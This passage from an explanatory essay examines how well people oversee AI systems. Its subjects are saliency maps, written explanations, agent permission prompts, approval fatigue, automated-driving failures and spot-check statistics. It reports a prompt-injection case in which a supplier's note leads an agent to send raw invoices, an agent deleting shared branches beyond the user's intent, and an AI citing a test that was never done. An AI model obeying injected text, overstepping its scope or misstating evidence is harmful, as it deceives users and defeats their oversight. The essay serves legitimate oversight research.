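| Useful explanation | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Merely persuasive explanation | 90% | 67% | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The persuasive explanation makes the reviewer require more evidence before rejecting an answer, without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Average accuracy still improves if the AI is usually right. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the reviewer makes 770 correct decisions without explanations and 843 with persuasive ones, but accepts 67 wrong answers instead of 50.

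When an experiment reports only average accuracy, explanations that merely persuade reviewers can therefore appear to help them. If all the AI's advice is correct, the experiment can't distinguish persuasion from help. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice.

### How a saliency map works

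Grad-CAM, a common method, starts from a network that has divided an image into a coarse grid and measured how strongly many visual features appear in each cell. As *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* explains, it uses gradients, which measure how much the score for an answer such as "pneumonia" would change if a feature became slightly stronger. The value for cell x is

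max(0, Σ wₖAₖ(x))

where Aₖ(x) is the strength of feature k in that cell and wₖ is the average effect of that feature on the score. Suppose cloudiness has a weight of 2 and sharp edges have a weight of −1. A cell with a cloudiness of 3 and an edge strength of 1 gets a value of 5 and a bright colour. A cell with no cloudiness and an edge strength of 2 would get −2, which the formula turns into zero, so it gets no colour. The software then stretches the grid over the original image.

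In many common networks the grid is only 7 cells by 7, so each cell covers a 5-centimetre width of a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide. *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on classifying chest X-rays, therefore warns readers to treat Grad-CAM as a rough guide to the location of disease, not an outline of it.

A saliency map can highlight the right place even when the model has misinterpreted it. If the model's answer is "two normal kidneys", the map might colour both kidneys whether or not they are joined. The band of tissue between them could stay blank because the network didn't detect it, or because the network treated it as evidence against "normal", which the map's formula sets to zero. Software that draws maps only for the diseases it reports will draw nothing for a disease it missed.

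### Testing the maps

Researchers can compare a saliency map with a radiologist's outline of the disease. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* did this for 912 images and found an average overlap of 0.72. Overlap here is the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the area covered by either one. Two patches of equal size would score 0.72 if each covered 84% of the other. The maps missed or barely marked the lesion in only three to five images, but these typically showed nodules that a reviewer is also likely to miss, either because they were under 3 millimetres or because they were faint and near the edge of the lung.

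In the same paper, three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw the maps. They always read the images without maps first, so a second look could explain some of the gain.

A saliency map may look reasonable even when the model's answer is wrong. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a paper on tuberculosis screening, shows maps for X-rays that the model wrongly called abnormal as well as for those it got right. It compares two mapping methods, which usually marked similar areas but sometimes differed on the abnormality's extent and severity. When two maps of the same answer differ, at least one gives an incomplete picture of how the model reached it.

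A saliency map can also look wrong when the model's answer is right. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 maps from correct classifications and judged that 9% showed the model responding to irrelevant marks on the image. A reviewer who rejected every answer with a suspicious map would have rejected those correct answers too.

### Maps that exposed a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in which heatmaps should have revealed the model's mistakes. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All saw AI predictions for some patients, and 226 also saw heatmaps with the predictions, according to The Hospitalist.

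The researchers had deliberately trained some of the models to be biased. One rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that that model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. In this case, the maps did reflect how the model worked.

Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A model trained to be reasonably accurate raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, a gain that could be due to chance, according to Healthcare Dive.

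Pneumonia is a plausible diagnosis for an 80-year-old, but bone density is an odd reason to diagnose it. The heatmaps therefore gave clinicians a visible clue to the error, but they made little use of it. According to Jabbour, this is because clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who doesn't know how a biased model behaves might dismiss colour outside the lungs as noise. A clinician who recognises the problem still has to work out the diagnosis without the AI's help.

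The same maps might be more useful to people who audit the model. A clinician sees one patient's map, while a developer who looks at hundreds could notice that the model keeps highlighting bones. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign that the patient was about to die. That is a good reason to fix the model, even if knowing it doesn't help a doctor decide about any particular patient.

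### Heatmaps for students and professionals

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested heatmaps and diagnoses separately. They gave 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers three X-ray examinations each of an arm or hand, chosen at random from 21. Participants looked for an abnormality on their own, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis and its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

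| | Accuracy without AI | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Professionals, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Professionals, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

By the end, both groups had improved where the AI was right and gotten worse where it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, students lost 9.6 points and professionals lost 4.3. Students also said more often than professionals that the heatmaps and diagnoses had changed their minds.

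The heatmaps alone seem to have helped little, even where the AI was right. Most of the changes after the heatmap were small enough to be due to chance, but on X-rays that showed an abnormality, accuracy across all participants fell from 66% to 58%, a statistically significant drop. One possible reason is that participants saw the heatmap before they knew which diagnosis it was meant to support. They could have taken a bright patch on a wrist as a sign of a fracture or as the place where the AI had ruled one out.

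This was a hard test for saliency maps, because the AI performed poorly and 43% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone. But saliency maps also add little when the AI and the readers are better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

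### Explanations in words

Language models can explain an answer in sentences, which are easier to follow than the coloured patches on a saliency map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these explanations are also easier to check. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

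The researchers asked 623 people without medical training whether skin marks were melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or ordinary moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar photographs, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with judging alone, in percentage points:

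| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the highest average accuracy, but they also reduced accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. They seem to have worked almost entirely by persuading people to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People were right about 70% of the time on their own. If that rate was the same for the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, people accepted 79% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones with the confidence score alone, and 83% and 51% with a written explanation. Sensitivity, which measures how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones, is then 0.93 without the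 explanation and 0.94 with it.

This doesn't show in the average because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same, reviewers would do better on average with written explanations than with the confidence score whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, even though they would miss more of its errors.

Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented features. More often, they included real warning signs that the photograph showed only partly or unclearly. In one case, the AI called an irregular but non-cancerous mole a melanoma, and the explanation was that its two halves didn't match. A layperson could see that the mole was lopsided and feel that they had checked the answer. But melanomas and irregular moles can both be lopsided, so this check can't distinguish between them. The researchers' instructions to the language model may also have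 made its tone more confident.

### Do doctors resist bad explanations?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming a skin disease without a list of options. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the AI's answer and confidence alone, and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong AI answers hardly changed the physicians' accuracy.

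The researchers interpret this as resistance to the AI's errors, but physicians who were right only about one time in nine could not become much less accurate. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have deferred to the AI without becoming less accurate. To measure deference, we would need to know how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer.

Better evidence for the role of expertise comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did. The physicians' resistance also had limits. When they saw the AI's answer before making their own judgment, written explanations raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right.

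Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, measured how often doctors accepted wrong answers. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans, ranging from easy to difficult. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

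Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. They accepted 91% to 94% of GPT-4's right answers, depending on whether the reasoning was also right, and 30% of its wrong ones. Those who saw only a diagnosis accepted 81% to 90% of right answers and 25% to 31% of wrong ones. The reasoning seems to have led radiologists to accept more right answers without much changing how many wrong ones they accepted.

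Radiologists did worse with the list of five diagnoses, giving the top one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of anything else.

GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so the groups saw wrong answers on different cases. In the cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The experiment is still the best evidence here that a written explanation can help experts without making them more likely to accept wrong answers.

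### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) showed this with mazes. Across five experiments, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

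In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large, 50-by-50 mazes, people with the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Following a line to check whether it hits a wall takes much less effort than solving a maze that large. People who got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. The directions were tedious to match to the maze.

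People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on AI partly because they decide checking isn't worth the effort.

In a small exploratory test, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject an answer when the mistake is obvious, but a real AI that could mark its own mistakes could correct them instead. The explanations in these experiments also exposed errors unusually clearly, because every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible path.

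Fok and Weld (2023) generalise the result in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that explanations help people make better decisions with an AI only to the extent that they let people verify its answer. They count an explanation as helpful only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which is a demanding test.

Fok and Weld list 29 earlier comparisons. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone, and better than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In 21 of the others, the person and the AI together did not beat both working alone. In the remaining three they did, but people did as well with just the answer and confidence. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already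 public. They also treat ease of checking as a matter of degree, which makes it harder to refute their theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer.

On this view, an explanation of a single answer doesn't have to describe how the model reached it. A proof can be useful even if the mathematician first guessed the result. Even a perfectly accurate account of the model's calculations may not help a reviewer who can't tell from it whether the answer is right.

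### An explanation to check and one that sounds right

Fok and Weld give two examples of an AI explaining its answer by highlighting text. In the first, the AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia article that gives his birthplace. The reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, the AI says a film review is positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to find the mistake, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

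Suppose the draft about the man with the horseshoe kidney came with this explanation: "Both kidneys have smooth outlines and show no swelling, so they appear normal." Both observations might be true, because a horseshoe kidney can have a smooth outline and no swelling. A radiologist could confirm them and become more confident in the wrong answer.

A better explanation would be "The lower ends of the kidneys are separate, as slices 61 to 68 show." The claim is false, but the radiologist can open those eight slices and see the band of tissue joining them. By the earlier calculation, a check that quick is worthwhile even though horseshoe kidneys are rare.

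But the AI would have to choose the right slices. A model biased toward reporting two separate kidneys might cite slices higher up, where even these kidneys look separate. This would be the same mistake as highlighting the start of the film review.

Reviewers also have to check the evidence an explanation cites. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case from the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. A woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI instead suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that the physicians had never received. Anyone who looked for the test would have found it missing from the case. Bihorac doesn't report how many physicians noticed.

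Omissions are harder to expose in this way. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but Fok and Weld point out that an invalid path doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, one slice can show that the kidneys are joined, but no single slice can show that the rest of the abdomen is normal. An AI could link every sentence of its draft to a slice that supports it and still leave out a tumour.

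## Approving the actions of software agents and robots

A radiologist who doubts a draft can leave it unsigned and look at the scan again. Reviewers have less chance to reconsider when the AI acts by itself. A software agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, changing files and sending messages. Many agents ask a person for permission before some of these steps. The requests arrive one at a time, often while the person is doing other work, and nearly all are harmless.

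A harmful request can look the same as a harmless one. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the invoices, not just the totals, into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user approved this recipient and was expecting a file like this, so they would find nothing wrong even if they read the permission request carefully.

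Reviewers can also miss what a command does when they see only its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

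Software agents can take actions that can't be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. It is likely to produce plausible errors, because each step looks like a sensible way to do what the user asked.

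The formula for checking time shows how much irreversibility matters. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a person needs half a minute on average to recognise the danger. If the damage takes ten hours to repair, the person should spend five to six seconds on each prompt. If the damage is permanent and as bad as losing 100 hours, the person should spend about 75 seconds. Quick approval is therefore reasonable for most commands, but only if people can tell which ones are irreversible.

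### Missing an obvious danger

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how closely people read these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code, its coding agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only the text on the screen was different, so approving the command did no harm.

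Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have helped little, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

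The decline fits what developers call approval fatigue, in which people who have answered many prompts stop paying attention to what they are approving. The vigilance decrement could also have contributed. But testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session, so fatigue from that session can't explain most of the misses. They may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve" before the session. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

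Anthropic's usage data show a similar habit. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This contrast suggests that people read plans more closely than commands, though neither figure measures how well they catch errors. A careful person would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every command were safe, and people can reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

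Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Users who leave the checks on can face hundreds of prompts in a session. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

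Anthropic published the experiment to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had little reason to protect a test environment, since they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion but are weak evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen between the two modes themselves, and an AI model graded the harm.

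The experiment also provides little evidence about plausible errors, because Anthropic meant the command to be obviously dangerous. Only the prompt around it, which looked like all the others, matched expectations. People who approve a prompt without reading it would approve it whether the command inside was plausible or absurd.

### When people do read the prompt

People can do much better when supervision is their whole task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond the requests. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested actions and only 6% of the required ones. Each prompt described the action in plain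 language, which probably helped.

Of the 34 people in this group, 30 (88%) let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Only 21% to 35% approved each of the other six unrequested actions, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. A helpful assistant might call the airport, so this result fits the idea that plausible errors escape reviewers. But the call was also the least harmful of the seven actions, and some participants may have welcomed it.

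Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people stricter. In a second group, an automated reviewer handled eight routine actions, leaving participants ten prompts. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% for those who saw all 18. This suggests that cutting a few prompts isn't enough to make people examine the rest more closely, but it doesn't rule out approval fatigue, because a session this short may not tire anyone.

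Hossain and colleagues tested whether it helps to show people more. They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Two thirds of the unsafe requests were harmful only because of earlier steps, like the one to send report.csv. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
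|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The last two columns, calculated from the pooled approvals, suggest that more context made people both more willing to refuse and better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. In the invoice example, the summary showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and the user's instruction to send only totals appeared on the same screen. The summary's advantage over the log could be due to chance. The summary also had no advantage when the harm depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe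 requests with either display.

Half the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe. Such requests are rare in ordinary use, so people would probably miss a larger share of them. Also, few people would spend half a minute on each of a hundred prompts.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than tedious prompts. They build on an idea that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared for the rare occasions when they have to step in.

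Mitchell and colleagues summarise their argument about AI agents as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that users stop doing the work that taught them to recognise mistakes. Users also lose track of what the agent is doing, because it produces plans and results faster than anyone can read them. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may come to produce confident, easily skimmed output that discourages checking.

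Their paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. There is good evidence that people become less attentive while supervising, and Anthropic's results add to it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite interviews in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

There is much less evidence that people lose the ability to oversee agents. Some of it is users' own accounts, and some comes from other kinds of automation. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this may only be because they were doing less of the work at the time. In a more relevant experiment by Balepur and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, students with coding agents did better on the initial task but understood the code less well. This shows that people understand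 less of what they didn't write, but not that they have lost a skill. To show lasting harm, researchers would have to test the same people's unaided ability to find errors before and after months of using agents.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility and have not observed it. The worry is still reasonable, because users who approve 97% of prompts give developers almost no information about which actions were good.

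Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but say that no display can make up for long hours or a user's lack of expertise. Hossain and colleagues found evidence for both sides. Better prompts more than halved the share of unsafe requests that people approved, but people still approved nearly a quarter of them.

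### What a robot's supervisor sees

A robot can act on a false assumption about an object or the layout of a room. Suppose a kitchen robot has to clear a pot from the stove, and its software plans as if the pot were empty when it is full of hot soup. The supervisor's screen shows a plan to grip the pot, lift it and tip it into the rack. That would be right for an empty pot, and the arm moves as smoothly as usual, so the supervisor sees nothing wrong until the soup spills, when it is too late to refuse permission.

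Researchers who study automated driving call a similar problem a silent failure. The software misreads the road, but the car drives on normally and gives no warning. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), documents a fatal case. In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

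The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her previous positions each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, partly so that the human operator could take over. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

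The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and that fatigue played no part. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber's supervision. Five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second operator in each car, and its managers rarely watched the recordings from the in-car cameras. Uber later brought back the second operator and added a system that raises an alert when the driver looks away.

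This operator wasn't watching the road, so the crash doesn't show that normal driving can mislead an attentive one. An experiment by Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, comes closer to showing this. In a simulator, 48 drivers each encountered six silent failures, in events such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. Drivers failed to take over in about 15% of the events. They did worse at night and when something initially hid the hazard. All of them had practised with a silent failure beforehand, so drivers who aren't expecting one might do worse.

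Some drivers saw boxes on the windscreen around objects the car had detected, or a line showing its planned path. During a failure, the hazard had no box or the line ran straight through it. Drivers with only the boxes reported more awareness of the situation than drivers with no display. Those with only the line reported more trust in the car, even though its plans were failing. The type of display had no significant direct effect on how often drivers took over, although Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that displays can help by making drivers more aware.

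A remote supervisor can also turn a safe action into an unsafe one. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, another car then passed the bus, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but nobody crashed. The assistant may have taken the passing car as a sign that the bus was about to leave. One incident can't show how often remote assistants make such mistakes.

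Evidence about people supervising other robots is scarcer still. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) measured how reliable a robot arm seemed to 326 people who watched videos of it trying to put a bottle in a bin, but not whether they would have stopped it. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) had 18 people watch for hazards facing automated ground and aerial vehicles, and compared visual displays with tactile ones. In *FRAMES* (2026), an automated monitor detected 48 of 50 failures by a humanoid robot, including every case where the robot picked up the wrong object, but this doesn't show how many a person would have caught.

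No recent experiment seems to have measured how often people stop a robot that is acting on a plausible but false assumption. Such an experiment would have to record when people stopped the robot as well as whether they noticed the error, because a supervisor might notice it too late to prevent harm, such as when the robot is already spilling soup.

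## What spot checks show when some errors are hard to see

Few organisations have enough staff to review everything an AI produces, so many have people check only a sample of its outputs. Managers use these spot checks to judge how often the AI is wrong, whether it is improving, and whether staff can safely check less. If reviewers miss many of the errors in the sample, managers can be wrong in all three judgements.

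If reviewers raise no false alarms, the share of outputs they report as wrong is

reported rate = true rate × catch rate

Reviewers who catch half of the errors will report an error rate half as high as the true one.

### An improvement that looks too good

Suppose a hospital takes a random sample of 500 AI drafts with the same mix as the invented population. Twenty are wrong, and half of those errors are odd and half plausible. The reviewers catch 90% of the odd errors and 20% of the plausible ones. The developers then stop the software from making any odd errors, which is a natural priority because nearly all the errors they hear about are odd. The hospital checks another 500 drafts:

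| | First check | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Odd errors in the sample | 10 | 0 |
| Plausible errors in the sample | 10 | 10 |
| True error rate | 4% | 2% |
| Errors the reviewers find | 9 + 2 = 11 | 2 |
| Reported error rate | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Catch rate | 55% | 20% |

The true error rate has halved, but the reported rate has fallen by 82%. The reviewers are as good as before at catching each kind of error, but their overall catch rate fell because the errors they were good at catching are gone.

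The hospital may then check less. In the earlier example, where a missed error took up ten hours, checking was not worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%. A manager who believed the reported 0.4% would stop the checks, even though 2% of drafts are wrong.

A more cautious manager might halve the time reviewers spend on each draft. If every minute has the same chance of revealing a plausible error, the catch rate falls from 20% to about 11%, and the next spot check shows an error rate of 0.2%. The software hasn't changed but seems to have improved again, which gives the manager a reason to trust it more and check even less. This can continue until an error does enough visible harm that somebody investigates. The spot checks might also fail to show if the software got worse in the meantime.

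### The count depends on who is counting

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial ambient scribes wrote for recorded or scripted consultations. AI models proposed possible errors, and other models tried to refute them. At least one proposed error survived in 31.3% of the notes.

The researchers' reviewing model upheld 9% of a sample of proposed errors under a strict instruction and 79% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital that rewrites its reviewers' instructions between two spot checks therefore can't tell whether the AI has changed. The strict standard also rejected some real errors. A physician reviewed nine rejected candidates that the panel had rated important and considered all nine genuine failures.

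Fox and colleagues also describe a scribe company's study of 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI's notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged many things that didn't matter. No study seems to have settled this by planting known errors in the output of a clinical AI in routine use and tracking how many the staff catch over time.

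False alarms complicate the count further. If reviewers flag a share F of the correct outputs and catch a share H of the wrong ones, the true error rate is

(reported rate − F) ÷ (H − F)

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the hospital's first spot check would report an error rate of about 3.2%. Nearly a third of the reported errors would be false alarms, so the result's closeness to 4% would be misleading.

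The correction is also unstable when reviewers are poor at telling wrong outputs from right ones. If they catch 20% of errors and wrongly flag 1% of correct outputs, one extra report in a sample of 500 raises the estimated error rate by about a percentage point. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when AI models judge other models' answers. People have to label some answers to measure a judge's mistakes well enough to correct for them. On a text benchmark, only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and model would have needed fewer labels than having people check a random sample directly, and on questions with pictures, none would have. A judge that accepts nearly everything can seem accurate when most answers are right, but it catches few of the wrong ones.

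### What a clean spot check proves

Suppose reviewers check n outputs and find no errors. If they catch every error and the true error rate is q, the chance of finding none is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. If reviewers find no errors in 500 outputs, that limit is 0.6%.

If reviewers catch only a share s of the errors, the limit becomes

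3 ÷ (s × n)

If reviewers catch 20% of errors, 500 clean outputs show only that the error rate is below 3%. The hospital's improved software, which is wrong 2% of the time, has a 13% chance of producing no reported errors in a check of 500 drafts and a 67% chance in a check of 100. *Counting the Bandages* requires 352 clean drafts before a reviewer can stop checking, but at this catch rate the number rises to about 1,770.

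The catch rate is itself an estimate. If a hospital plants 20 errors and its reviewers find four, the best estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. If it is 6%, reviewers could find no errors in 500 drafts even with an error rate of 10%.

### Estimating what reviewers miss

A seeded error is a known error that an organisation plants among real outputs. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used seeded errors to test an AI that looks for errors in published AI papers. The AI found 60% of the 90 seeded errors. It also found 263 genuine errors in 60 papers. If the genuine errors were as easy to find as the seeded ones, those papers contained about 440 in total.

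That assumption often fails for plausible errors. If the hospital planted only odd errors, it would measure a catch rate of 90% and barely correct the reported 0.4%. It would do better to plant both kinds and correct for each separately. Its reviewers found two plausible errors and catch 20% of such errors, so dividing two by 0.2 gives the correct total of 10. But the hospital can plant only the kinds of plausible error it knows its software makes, and it may never have noticed some kinds.

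Planting too many errors also makes reviewers look better than they are, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend recording false alarms too, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Instead of planting errors, an organisation can wait for real ones to be discovered, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did with cancers that appeared after a normal result. This measures errors that matter, but it is slow, and the AI may have changed by the time the results arrive. It also misses errors that never cause visible problems. A man with a horseshoe kidney may live his whole life without anyone discovering that a scan report was wrong, and other doctors may repeat the mistake in his records.

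Two people can also review the same outputs independently. The overlap between their finds then gives an estimate of the total, a method called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals. If the reviewers find a and b errors, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

a × b ÷ m

A second reviewer who finds half of the errors the first reviewer found probably finds about half of all errors.

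This method underestimates the total if some errors are hard for both reviewers to see. In the hospital's first sample, each reviewer would find 11 errors on average, and they would have about 8.5 in common, nearly all of them odd. The estimated total is 11 × 11 ÷ 8.5, or about 14. Together the reviewers would have found 13.5, so they would seem to have missed hardly any errors, but they would actually have missed 6.5.

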